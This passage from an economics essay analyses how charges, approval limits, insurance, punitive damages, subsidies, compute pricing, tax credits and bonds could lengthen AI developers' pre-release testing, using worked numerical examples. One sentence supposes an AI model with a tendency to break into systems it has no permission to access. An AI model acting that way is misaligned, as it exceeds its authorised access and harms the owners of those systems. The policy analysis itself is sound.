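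A small test often gives no result. In this example, the planner's test has only an 8% chance of giving one, compared with 80% for the developer's, and neither would release the model without a result. The planner accepts the lower chance because most of the harm from enlarging the test would fall on people outside it. The developer's test is too large, but the problem is the same as under-testing, because a "test" on 64% of the population exposes people almost as much as a full release does.

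If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, an ex-post charge equal to the harm done to everyone else solves the problem. The developer already collects the model's full value through the price. Once it also pays for the full harm, each decision changes its expected profit by as much as it changes social welfare, so it chooses the planner's 0.64% and withdraws the model whenever the planner would.

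### When developers and regulators disagree

Developers and regulators may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Guerreiro and colleagues note that even pioneers of AI differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could warn about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such warnings overblown. People who build AI models may well be optimistic, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are never more worried than the regulator.

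An optimistic developer underestimates an ex-post charge because it doesn't expect to pay it. Suppose the developer thinks its model has a 10% chance of being harmful and the regulator thinks the chance is 20%. With the full ex-post charge, the developer tests on 5.1% of the population, eight times as many people as the regulator wants. If the developer put the chance at 3%, it would release the model to everyone immediately, with or without the charge.

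In the running example, a developer that thinks the risk is half as large as it is also halves the expected benefit of testing:

t = 2 × ln(0.025 × $8bn / $40m) = 2 × ln 5 = 3.2 months

Optimism cuts testing by 1.4 months here. This doesn't justify dropping the charge, because without it an optimistic developer would test for only about two weeks. The regulator could correct for the optimism by raising the charge to $14bn. Doubling it to $12bn would not be enough, because the developer also underestimates its own $2bn loss.

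An ex-ante charge avoids most of this error, because the developer pays according to the regulator's estimate and underestimates only its own losses. In the running example, the developer would test for 4.3 months, close to the 4.6 it would choose if it agreed with the regulator. In the beta-test example, the first release drops from 5.1% to 1.1% of the population.

Guerreiro and colleagues make two corrections to reach the optimum exactly. The first adds the amount by which the developer underestimates its own losses, $7.50 per tester here, and reduces the first release to 0.8%. An optimistic developer is also more confident than the regulator that the test result will let it sell to everyone, so it values the information at $9 per person, while the regulator values it at $8. The second correction charges the developer the extra dollar, multiplied by the chance that the test gives a result,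 and brings the first release down to the optimum of 0.64%.

Both corrections depend on what the developer believes, which outsiders can't observe. The regulator can't rely on asking, because a developer pays less if it claims to be pessimistic. If the regulator has to charge every developer the same rate per user, even the best rate is right only on average. The most optimistic developers then test on too many people, and the most pessimistic test on too few.

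Guerreiro and colleagues prove that such a charge misses the optimum, but they do not estimate by how much. With the numbers above, the uncorrected ex-ante charge achieves about 90% of the net benefit of the planner's test, whereas under the ex-post charge the test does more harm than good. The percentage would change with different numbers, but a charge can be well worth having even if it falls short of the optimum.

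### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues' preferred remedy is a limit on the number of users. The regulator first decides whether an AI model is safe enough for immediate release. If it isn't, the developer may sell to no more testers than the planner would choose. After the test, the regulator either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the AI model. Every developer in the paper's economic model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and wants a larger test than the limit allows. They therefore all test on exactly the permitted number, so the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes.

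A steep enough tax would do the same as approval. Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that takes all of a developer's revenue, and the value of what it learns, unless it chooses the right number of testers. So approval has an advantage only over taxes that charge the same rate for every user, and only when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. A more cautious developer would test on fewer people than the limit allows, and the limit could not make it test on more.

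An objection that is harder to answer is that "optimal" here means optimal according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's risk estimate of 10% is correct, the best first release is to 5.1% of the population, and a limit of 0.64% is far too strict. The regulator must also know the AI model's value, the harm it might do and how quickly a test produces information. The analysis also assumes that everyone sees the test results, but a real developer usually runs the test and sees them first.

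Regulators have experience with limited trials. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a few customers under supervision. More than 50 regulators have since copied the idea, and the EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues see the European approach as close to their proposal. They say the United States relies more on lawsuits after harm, which works well if developers know the risks better than regulators do.

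Their model has only one developer, and competition would change several of its results. Because of business stealing, an ex-post charge equal to the full harm would no longer be enough, even if everyone agreed about the risk. Each developer might also wait for the other to run a beta test, since the results are public. Choi and colleagues describe this kind of excessive waiting. Approval can act as a common rule if the regulator sets the same limit and decision date for competing models. If it approves them one at a time, early approval gives a developer a head start, so developers will lobby for it.

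Competition may also affect what the regulator learns. An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, reports a finding by the economists Steven Callander and Hongyi Li that more competition makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from firms. An incumbent, like the regulator, wants only innovations that improve on existing products, but an entrant has nothing to lose from replacing those products, so it pushes for approval whenever it would profit.

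The model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) gives a more favourable result for ex-ante charges. In it, two competing technologies may each turn out to be harmful, and people find out only by using them. If a technology has a 10% chance of being harmful and half the economy uses it without any harm appearing, everyone lowers the estimate to 5.3%. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, an unrestricted ex-ante charge reaches the social optimum in this setting. The result probably differs because everyone in Gans's model starts with the same estimate, so the charge needs no correction for private beliefs.

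Gans argues for ex-post liability over bans and other restrictions imposed in advance, because liability makes firms take account of possible harm. This works best if firms correctly estimate how likely the harm is. Anyone choosing between the two papers' advice therefore needs to know how far developers and regulators disagree about that likelihood, and which side is wrong.

### When the full charge is too high

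The economist James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a charge equal to the external cost can make things worse if the firm is a monopolist. A monopolist sells less than would be best for its customers in order to keep its price high. If its product also harms outsiders, the low sales already limit that harm, so a full charge may reduce sales too far.

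Suppose a developer can sell 40m subscriptions at $60 each, and selling another million always requires a $1 price cut. Each subscription costs $20 to supply and does $50 of harm to outsiders. The best price for society is $70, the sum of the two costs, at which the developer would sell 30m subscriptions. Without a charge, a monopolist maximizes its profit by selling 40m. If it is charged the full $50 for each subscription, it sells only 15m. A charge of $20 would lead it to sell 30m.

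A. H. Barnett worked out the general rule in *The Pigouvian Tax Rule under Monopoly* (1980). In a simple case like this one, the regulator sets the charge equal to the harm minus the gap between the price and marginal revenue, which is the revenue from one more sale less what the developer loses by cutting the price on all the others. At 30m subscriptions, the price is $70 and marginal revenue is $40, so the gap is $30. The harm is $50, so the charge is $50 − $30 = $20.

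The corresponding problem for testing time is that a developer ignores what its users lose while they wait. If that loss were $42m a month, the social optimum would fall to 3.6 months of testing. A $6bn charge would still lead to 4.6 months, and the right charge would be only $2.8bn. If users lost $15m a month, the full $6bn charge would be exactly right, because the loss the developer ignores would equal the business stealing it wrongly counts.

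Developers could use Buchanan's argument against any charge, so the strength of their market power matters. Where rivals offer similar models, a developer has little power to hold back sales. The argument is stronger for a developer far ahead of the rest. The developer in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is a monopolist, but the argument doesn't apply to it. All its customers value the product equally, so it can charge them the full value without losing any sales.

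### Developers that cannot pay

The opposite problem arises if a developer doesn't have $6bn. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it treats any harm beyond that amount as if it were free and takes too little care. Suppose the developer in the example can pay at most $3bn after an accident. With its own $2bn loss, it acts as if an accident cost $5bn:

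t = 2 × ln(0.05 × $5bn / $40m) = 2 × ln 6.25 = 3.7 months

The shortfall in testing grows with the harm an accident does to third parties. If that harm were $50bn instead of $5bn, the socially optimal testing time would rise to 9.3 months, but the developer would still stop after 3.7 months.

A negligence rule doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Complying with the 5.5-month testing standard still costs the developer $234m. If it can pay only $3bn in damages, it can stop testing at 3.7 months and expect total costs of $227m, so it ignores the standard. If it could pay $4bn, it would comply.

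The failures also add up. A developer that can pay only $3bn and thinks the risk is half as large as it is would test for 2.3 months. The table gives the cost of each outcome to everyone, using the true risk:

| Charge per accident | Months of testing | Total expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | $366m |
| $6bn | 4.6 | $195m |
| $6bn, developer can pay $3bn | 3.7 | $220m |
| $6bn, developer halves the risk | 3.2 | $240m |
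| $6bn, both problems | 2.3 | $313m |
| $10.8bn | 5.5 | $189m |

Charging in advance makes the sums much smaller. A developer that could never pay $6bn after an accident may be able to pay $60m before release, which is the ex-ante charge at 4.6 months. To set that charge, the regulator has to estimate the risk.

Guerreiro and colleagues examine limited liability by assuming that a developer can never pay more than its revenue in the same period. Ex-ante charges still lead to the right decision about full release, because the limit applies only if the expected harm to others exceeds revenue, and the charge then takes all the revenue, leaving the developer no reason to sell. But the beta test is too large, because the developer will give up a period's revenue to learn something valuable while others bear the rest of the harm. In a numerical example where the developer and the regulator agree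 about the risk, the developer tests on 33% of the population under an ex-post charge limited to revenue. Under an ex-ante charge with the same limit, it tests on 7%, still about eleven times the planner's 0.64%. The 2023 version of the paper described ex-ante charges as effective under limited liability without this qualification.

### Making developers insure

When firms may be unable to pay in full for the harm they cause, governments often make them buy insurance, as they do with drivers. The insurer pays for the accident, and the developer pays a premium it can afford. The effect on testing depends on whether the insurer can tell how much testing the developer has done.

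Suppose an insurer in the example covers the $6bn of harm to others and sets its premium at the expected payout. If the insurer knows how long the developer tested, it charges $240m after 1.8 months of testing and $60m after 4.6 months. Because longer testing lowers its premium, the developer tests for 4.6 months, as it would if it could pay the full charge itself.

If the insurer cannot judge the testing, it has to charge the same premium whatever the developer does. An accident then costs the developer only its own $2bn loss, so it goes back to testing for 1.8 months, compared with 3.7 months if it had no insurance and $3bn to lose. Compulsory insurance can therefore make developers less careful, although it ensures that victims receive compensation.

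Underground fuel tanks provide good evidence on how insurance compares with fines and regulation. Many petrol stations are owned by small businesses that could not pay for a serious leak. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines after a leak give too little incentive because small firms can escape them through bankruptcy, and that firms ignore official requirements to manage the risk. It also finds that insurance can lead to efficient precautions even where fines and requirements do not.

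A policy change in Michigan let researchers measure the effect. In 1988, new federal rules required tank owners to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to cover them, mostly at taxpayers' expense. Owners typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting. The funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money in the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance.

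Private insurers based their premiums on risk. In 2004, one large insurer's basic annual premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and an earlier leak added 10% to 20%. Over 30 years, the discount for a double-walled tank had a present value of more than $5,300, while the better tank cost about $3,000 more to buy. Owners therefore had a financial reason to replace old tanks before they leaked.

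Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states before and after the change, using records of about 236,000 tanks:

| | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's yearly rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Across about 26,000 sites, that is roughly 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan avoided about $400m in costs.

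Michigan's higher starting rate left it more room to improve, which could explain part of the difference. But catching up would not explain why its rate, which was above that of Illinois every year up to 1995, was below it in most years afterwards. Yin and colleagues also consider whether privately insured owners might hide leaks to keep their premiums down. They think this unlikely, because owners who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner closed or replaced a tank. The design's main weakness is that only one state changed its system, so anything else that reduced leaks in Michigan but not in its neighbours from 1995 onwards would appear as an effect of insurance.

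### Whether insurers would cover AI

The fuel-tank result supports premiums that vary with risk over public funds that charge everyone the same. Applying it to AI developers is harder. Tank insurers could learn from thousands of leaks at similar sites, and they could check a tank's age and material. There are only a few leading AI developers, they have had few serious accidents, and their models change every few months. An insurer would have to judge the quality of a developer's testing, which is difficult even for specialists.

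Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 *Financial Times* report that major insurers were trying to exclude AI liabilities from companies' policies. They read the exclusions as a sign of uncertainty about the risks and disagreement over how large they are. Some insurers might still sell specialised cover at a higher price, even if ordinary business policies exclude AI. But if a government made insurance compulsory and no insurer would sell it, the requirement would effectively ban new models.

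Insurers treated fuel tanks similarly at first. Cover was scarce and expensive in the 1980s, and many insurers refused tanks that fell short of the new technical standards. By 1997, owners could insure three modern tanks for between $825 and $1,350 a year. One insurer quoted $3,800 for three bare steel tanks from 1975, another quoted $5,610 and a third refused to cover them. That refusal may have been useful, because it pressured the owner to replace the tanks. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover a model until the developer had tested it properly.

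A government could also provide the insurance itself until a private market developed. Its premiums would have to vary with each developer's testing to avoid repeating the mistake of the tank funds. Political pressure makes this difficult. An official at the US Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that tank owners and state legislators tended to see the payments as an entitlement. Administrators were reluctant to withhold money from owners who had broken the rules, because that would have delayed the clean-up.

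### Punitive damages for near misses

No insurer could pay for the worst accidents. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes an accident that the developer can pay for but that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. The developer would then pay for the larger risk while the court can still collect the money.

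Suppose that for every hundred accidents costing other people $1bn each, developers cause one catastrophe costing $500bn. Spreading the cost of the catastrophe over the hundred smaller accidents adds $5bn to each. If the court adds this to the ordinary damages, the developer pays $6bn per smaller accident, and its expected payment covers both risks without anyone having to collect $500bn. The developer must still be able to pay $6bn, so this approach works best with insurance.

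The court also has to estimate how likely the catastrophe was, with much weaker evidence than it has about the accident that happened. Developers and regulators who disagree about the risk beforehand will probably still disagree in court. But with punitive damages, the court can at least examine a real accident and records of what the developer tested and knew.

The incentive is right only if the same testing prevents both small and large accidents. Longer testing may well prevent both if they have the same cause, such as a model's tendency to attack systems it has no permission to access. But a developer could also save money by preventing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. For example, it might block the minor break-ins that victims notice without removing the tendency behind them. Its payments would then fall, but the risk of a catastrophe would stay the same.

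## Paying for testing: subsidies, tax credits and cheaper compute

A government can also pay developers to test for longer. Like a charge, a subsidy discourages developers from stopping early, since those that do give up money they could have had. Taxpayers finance the subsidy and developers gain from it, so the industry is less likely to oppose it than a charge, but it may also attract new companies.

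### The subsidy in the example

At the social optimum of 5.5 months, more testing still lowers the accident risk by about 0.31 percentage points a month (0.05 × 1/16). The developer loses $2bn in an accident, so this is worth $6.25m a month to it. Waiting costs it $40m a month, and the subsidy has to cover the difference:

$40m − $6.25m = $33.75m per month of testing

Of this, $15m makes up for the sales the developer loses to its rival. The other $18.75m is the expected harm to everyone else that longer testing prevents (0.003125 × $6bn).

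A subsidy avoids two weaknesses of ex-post charges. A developer that could never pay $6bn after an accident can still accept $33.75m a month, and a developer that underestimates the risk still counts the subsidy in full. Under a $6bn charge, a developer that could pay only $3bn and halved the risk tested for 2.3 months. With the subsidy, it would test for

t = 2 × ln(0.025 × $2bn / $6.25m) = 2 × ln 8 = 4.2 months

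The total expected cost per model would be $204m instead of $313m.

The drawback is that paying for all 5.5 months of testing costs the government about $187m per model. The developer receives that money, so it isn't lost, but the taxes that finance it harm the economy somewhat. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy 30 cents, the subsidy costs the economy $56m, nearly a third of the $177m that longer testing saves.

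The developer would have tested for 1.8 months anyway, so the government could pay only for the months after that. Or it could make a single payment when the developer reaches 5.5 months. Going from 1.8 to 5.5 months costs the developer $81m, net of what it saves on its own accident losses, so a payment slightly above that would be enough to persuade it.

| Scheme | Outlay per model |
|---|---|
| $33.75m for every month | $187m |
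| $33.75m for every month beyond 1.8 | $125m |
| One payment on reaching 5.5 months | $81m |

The single payment is the cheapest option but leaves the least room for error. If the government offers $75m, the developer turns it down and goes back to 1.8 months of testing.

### A baseline that developers can game

To pay only for extra months of testing, the government has to know how long the developer would have tested without the subsidy. Nobody can observe that, so the obvious substitute is how long the developer tested its previous model.

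A developer that expects the scheme can then shorten its tests on purpose. Suppose it tests its current model for 0.8 months instead of 1.8. This saves it $40m in delay but adds $52m to its expected accident losses, a net cost of $12m. On its next model, it receives an extra $33.75m because the scheme pays for one more month of testing. The shorter test also adds $156m to the expected harm to everyone else.

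Updating the baseline with every model also removes most of the incentive. An extra month of testing earns the developer $33.75m now, but it raises the next baseline by a month. That costs the developer $33.75m on the next model, so its only gain is getting the money earlier.

The government could instead set one baseline for the whole industry, using testing times from before developers knew of the scheme. No developer could then lower the baseline by rushing a release. But careful developers would collect money for testing they would have done anyway, and those furthest below the baseline might not find it worth reaching. Paying for every month of testing avoids these problems but costs $62m more per model.

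### Cheaper compute for everyone, or for one developer

A government that cannot measure testing well could lower the price of something testing needs, such as compute (the computing power that developers use to build and run models). But developers also use compute to make models more capable. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model how developers would divide compute between these uses.

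In this model, developers race for a single prize. Each buys compute and splits it between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of everyone's performance. If there is a disaster, nobody wins the prize and every developer bears a loss. Performance and safety depend on compute as follows:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

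Safety is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

Suppose compute becomes so cheap that a developer buys four times as much for both purposes. Its safety changes by a factor of 4^(α − θβ). Suppose also that α and β are both 0.5 and that the odds of avoiding a disaster start at 9 to 1, a 90% chance. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise to 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If θ is 1.5, they fall to 6.4 to 1, or 86%. Jensen and colleagues find that, with identical developers, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if it is above. The effect also reverses in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of a race,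 but there the direction depends on the size of the market.

There is little evidence on θ. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that helpful and harmless language models scale similarly with size, which points to the favourable case. But keeping a model's conversation harmless is only a small part of avoiding a disaster.

The question already has some practical importance, because US companies can claim a federal research credit for certain rented computing. OpenAI wants the Treasury to widen the rule, according to *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, a Bloomberg Tax opinion column supporting the change. A wider credit would make compute cheaper for capability research as well as for testing, so whether it helped would depend on θ.

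If a subsidy makes compute far cheaper for one developer than for its rivals, they can't catch it, and it can win the race while using much of its compute for safety. In the model, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100% as that developer's compute price approaches zero. When compute gets cheaper for every developer, none gains an advantage, so each still has to spend on performance to keep up.

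A modest subsidy can do the opposite, even if it goes to the most safety-conscious developer. That developer still has to watch its rivals, and they skimp on safety to stay in the race. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the most safety-conscious developer is reliably better than subsidising its rival only if the rival thinks safety is far easier to achieve and the winner of the race alone can cause a disaster. When one developer was twice as productive as the other and θ was high, the best choice was to subsidise neither. They checked these results numerically for many parameter values but did not prove them.

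Making one developer unbeatable also creates something close to a monopoly, and that developer may still have too little incentive to test. In the running example, a developer with no rival to lose sales to would test for 2.8 months, which is a month longer than before but only about half of what would be best for society. The monopolist does better in Jensen and colleagues' model partly because the prize is fixed, so it loses nothing by winning late. They acknowledge that their result doesn't strictly hold if developers value having advanced AI sooner.

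In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the work, Jensen writes that price changes alone are not especially promising and expects more from discounts for developers that pass a safety audit. Such a discount is again a subsidy for testing, and someone has to judge the tests.

### Subsidies when customers want safety too

Developers sell many of their models to companies that build products on them, and those companies may want to avoid accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing companies. These could be travel agencies, for example, whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The agencies can add their own safety training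 before they compete for travellers, and only they pay for accidents.

The provider still has a reason to invest, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it keeps only part of what the extra safety is worth to them. Suppose its bargaining power gets it half of the gains through a flat subscription fee. Suppose also that its training transfers imperfectly to the agencies' tasks, with an exponent of 0.5 in Tsoy's formula. If the agencies still do some safety training themselves, the provider invests about

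0.5^(1 / (1 − 0.5)) = 25%

of the amount that would maximize the industry's total profit. The agencies together would gain by paying for more, but they negotiate their fees separately, after the provider has already invested.

Competition among the agencies has the opposite effect. Accidents raise an agency's cost per booking, so an agency with fewer accidents can undercut the others and take their customers. If five agencies sell fairly similar products (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and avoidable accident costs halve whenever the amount of safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency will have nearly twice as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit. Adding more agencies does not keep raising the amount, because each agency sells less and so saves less by preventing accidents.

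Business stealing shortens testing in the running example, but it rewards safety in Tsoy's model because safety training there causes no delay and each agency pays for its own accidents. Competition is more likely to improve safety when customers notice accidents and can hold the seller responsible.

Tsoy compares fines, audits and subsidies. Fines for accidents raise safety spending but lower profits. Audits that enforce a minimum standard can also raise safety spending. A moderate minimum for the provider can increase the industry's profit, because it forces investment that the agencies would together have been willing to finance, but a very strict minimum can drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits but require public money.

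The subsidy should go to the agencies if they do some of the safety work, and to the provider if the provider does all of it. Agencies that do some of the work respond to a more careful provider by doing less, so subsidising the provider would not make the finished products safer. Shifting part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider changes only the access fee, as in Coase's cattle example.

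Tsoy analyzes only lesser harms, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become predictably less frequent with more training data. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, and its main results also leave out harm to consumers that no company pays for, so they are of little use for addressing the $5bn of third-party harm in the running example.

### A tax credit for safety research

*AI Security Tax Incentive*, by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25% tax credit for research into AI security and responsible development. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on managing risks.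 The credit would last ten years and cover eight areas, including security and alignment but also data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration".

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the example of a fictional developer, Matrix, which earns $1bn before tax and spends $40m on qualifying research. A 25% credit on that spending is $10m. Haykel then describes the $10m as income on which Matrix pays no tax. A $10m credit would cut Matrix's tax bill by the full $10m, whereas exempting $10m of income at the 21% federal corporate rate would cut it by $2.1m, or about 5% of the research spending.

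The rule about the previous year's spending also needs clarifying. Suppose Matrix can claim the credit on all its spending in any year when it spends more than the year before. Raising its spending from $39m to $40m would earn it $10m. By alternating between $20m and $60m, it could collect $15m every other year, while a company that spent a steady $40m would get nothing. If the credit applies only to the increase, the extra $1m earns $250,000 but also raises next year's baseline by $1m, which cancels most of the reward, as a moving baseline does with testing time.

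Neither version lengthens testing much, because a research credit doesn't cover lost sales. Suppose $10m of the developer's $40m monthly cost goes on staff and compute, and the tax authority accepts all of it as research. The credit lowers the monthly cost to $37.5m, and the developer tests for 1.96 months instead of 1.83, or about four more days.

Research can still do a lot of good if it improves the tests. Suppose it doubles the rate at which testing reduces risk, from 0.5 to 1 in the exponent. A self-interested developer then stops testing slightly earlier, after 1.6 months, but with an accident risk of 2% instead of 4%. Excluding the cost of the research, the total expected cost per model falls from $366m to $200m, almost as low as under a $6bn charge. Because the credit requires publication, rivals could use the better tests too. This assumes that the research succeeds and that developers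 don't respond to it by racing faster.

### Credits for buyers and repayment after failures

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel combine a research credit with incentives for buyers and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) models the credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research into rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, but the subsidy changed where they spent it, and regulators approved hundreds of new drugs in the following decades. Arbel sees the same problem at OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of the company's compute but later left the team with 1% to 2%.

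There is no equivalent of a regulator's drug trials to show that safety research has worked. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine the categories later, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of their article. The categories include testing against deliberate attacks, so some red-teaming would qualify.

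The buyer credit would go to customers who choose certified AI models. Arbel suggests, for example, a credit worth 10% of what a business pays per token, the unit of text in which developers usually charge. This does compensate for lost sales, because a certified model becomes cheaper than its rivals. Suppose certification requires 5.5 months of testing. If the developer can raise its price by the full credit, $810m of sales would bring in the $81m it needs. If customers keep half of the credit, it would need $1.62bn of sales. Foreign developers would have the same incentive to get certified, as foreign manufacturers did when the United States subsidised energy-efficient appliances.

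Under the draft that Narotzki reviewed, developers would have to repay tax benefits if their AI systems later failed badly. They could also face surcharges for preventable risks, and the revenue would fund independent safety research. Repayment alone is a weak deterrent, because even the whole $187m subsidy in the example is only about 3% of the $6bn of harm an accident would do to others. A developer that never claimed the subsidy would have nothing to repay. The surcharges therefore matter more, but they also depend most on officials recognising which risks were preventable.

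### What research credits have achieved

Governments have subsidised research through the tax system for decades, and companies respond by spending more on it. *How Does Corporate Tax Policy Influence Innovation?* (Mulligan, Baid and Lakdawalla, 2025) reviews the evidence. One study of US firms found $1.80 of extra research spending per dollar of credit, and another, by Klassen and colleagues, found $2.96. Some estimates go up to $4.

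These figures probably overstate the effect of a credit like the one in Haykel's example. If each dollar of credit produced $2.96 of new research, Matrix's $10m credit would have caused about $30m of its $40m in research. Without the 25% discount, Matrix would have spent only $10m, which is hard to believe. According to *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*, the existing US credit pays up to 20% on spending above a base amount, so each dollar of it is associated with more new spending than a dollar of credit on the whole budget.

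The response can also be slow. Bloom and colleagues, whose study Mulligan and colleagues include, compared several rich countries between 1979 and 1997. When tax changes made research 10% cheaper, companies did 1% more of it in the short run and nearly 10% more in the long run. At the same rate, a 25% discount would lead Matrix to do about $1m of extra research at first and up to $10m eventually. Developers replace their AI models every few months, so much of the benefit might arrive several generations late.

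More spending doesn't necessarily mean more research. Guceri found that medium-sized British firms increased research spending by about 9% to 12% when its cost fell by 10%, but cautioned that relabelling ordinary staff and spending as research can account for almost all of such an increase. But when Britain extended tax relief to more small and medium-sized firms, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found a lasting rise in patents as well as spending, including at firms with related technology that received no relief. Mulligan and colleagues conclude that research credits reliably raise reported spending but have mixed effects on innovation.

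AI developers could easily relabel product work as safety work, since the two overlap. Arbel replies that it would make no economic sense to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research, which already attracts plenty of money, and that a developer caught doing so would damage its reputation. But a developer can relabel work without diverting any money. If Matrix reclassifies $40m of existing product work as "human-AI collaboration", it can claim $10m without changing what anyone does. The publication rule would help, since outsiders could see what the money had paid for. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also include audits in their design.

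### Subsidies attract entrants

Mulligan and colleagues note that research credits can encourage small, innovative firms to enter a market. New entrants are usually welcome in medicine, but in AI each one is another competitor and another possible source of accidents.

If the government pays for every month of testing, each developer in the example is $196m better off per model than without a subsidy. It gets $187m in payments and gains another $9m because its rival also tests for longer. A $6bn charge leaves it $39m worse off if the government keeps the money. The subsidy could therefore pay for AI models that would not otherwise be worth releasing.

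It would take about eleven entrants for the additional accidents alone to cancel the subsidy's safety benefit. An entrant that tests for 5.5 months causes $38m of expected harm to others, while the subsidy reduces the expected harm from the two existing developers by $405m. But each entrant would also cost taxpayers up to $187m, and a more crowded market might lead all developers to hurry. Jensen and colleagues' model can't be used to estimate the net effect of entry because the number of developers in it is fixed.

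The design of the subsidy affects which developers enter the market. An ordinary tax credit is no help in the short run to a developer with no taxable profit, and many new companies have none. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or letting loss-making developers sell it. This would reach small developers that need help with testing, but would also pay others to enter. Under a flat monthly rate, a small developer that loses only $5m a month by waiting would earn $28.75m a month by testing, and would do best never to release anything. The payments therefore have to stop at 5.5 months.

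A flat fee at release could finance the subsidy and remove most of the subsidy's attraction for new entrants. Tsoy mentions taxing the industry for a similar purpose. With a fee of $187m per model, a developer that tests for 5.5 months gets the whole fee back, while one that stops at 1.8 months gets back $62m and so pays $125m. Taxpayers pay nothing, and the incentive to test stays the same because the fee doesn't depend on testing time. However, Arbel recommends subsidies largely because US politicians resist anything that burdens developers, and they would probably resist this fee too.

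## Bargains between developers: payments, mutual promises and shared stakes

Charges and subsidies need a government willing to impose or pay them. Developers could instead bargain with one another, as Coase's farmer and cattle-raiser do. In the running example, the two developers would save $26m per model if both tested for 3.6 months, the joint optimum.

### What each side would accept

Suppose developer B wants developer A to test for 3.6 months instead of 1.8. The extra testing costs A about $70m in delay and saves it about $47m in expected accident losses, so A needs at least $23.4m to agree. B gains $26.3m in sales that A would otherwise have made, plus $23.3m because A's model is less likely to cause an accident that hurts B. B would therefore pay up to $49.6m. Any payment between $23.4m and $49.6m leaves both better off, and a payment of $36.5m would split the gain equally.

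B has to pay because developers are free to release when they like. If B had a legal right to make A test for 3.6 months, A would offer at most $23.4m for permission to stop at 1.8 months, and B would want at least $49.6m. They would make no deal, and A would still test for 3.6 months. This is Coase's result again, since the right affects who is richer but not how long A tests.

A has the same reason to want B to test longer. If both extend their testing, the payments cancel out, and each developer gives up $23.4m and gains $49.6m, for a net gain of $26.2m.

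If the developers are different enough, one still has to pay the other. Say A's model is more popular, so a month's delay costs A $60m, of which $35m goes to B. Acting alone, A would test for only one month, and extending that to 3.6 months would cost it $67m. A gains only $49.6m from B's longer testing, so it would refuse a swap without payment. But B now gains $133m from A's delay, and could afford to pay A anything between $17m and $110m on top of extending its own testing.

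### Mutual promises and bonds

A developer that has promised 3.6 months can still gain $23.4m by secretly stopping at 1.8, whether or not the other keeps its word. To prevent this, each could deposit a bond that it forfeits if an inspector catches it cheating. The expected loss from cheating has to exceed the gain, so the bond must be larger than $23.4m divided by the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Smallest bond that deters cheating |
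|---|---|
| 100% | $23m |
| 50% | $47m |
| 25% | $93m |
| 10% | $234m |

Small violations may determine how large the bond must be. A developer that skips only the last month of testing still gains $18.4m, most of what it would gain by stopping at 1.8 months, and the missing month is harder to notice. If an inspector has an 80% chance of catching the big violation but only a 40% chance of catching the small one, deterring the big one requires a $29m bond and deterring the small one requires a $46m bond.

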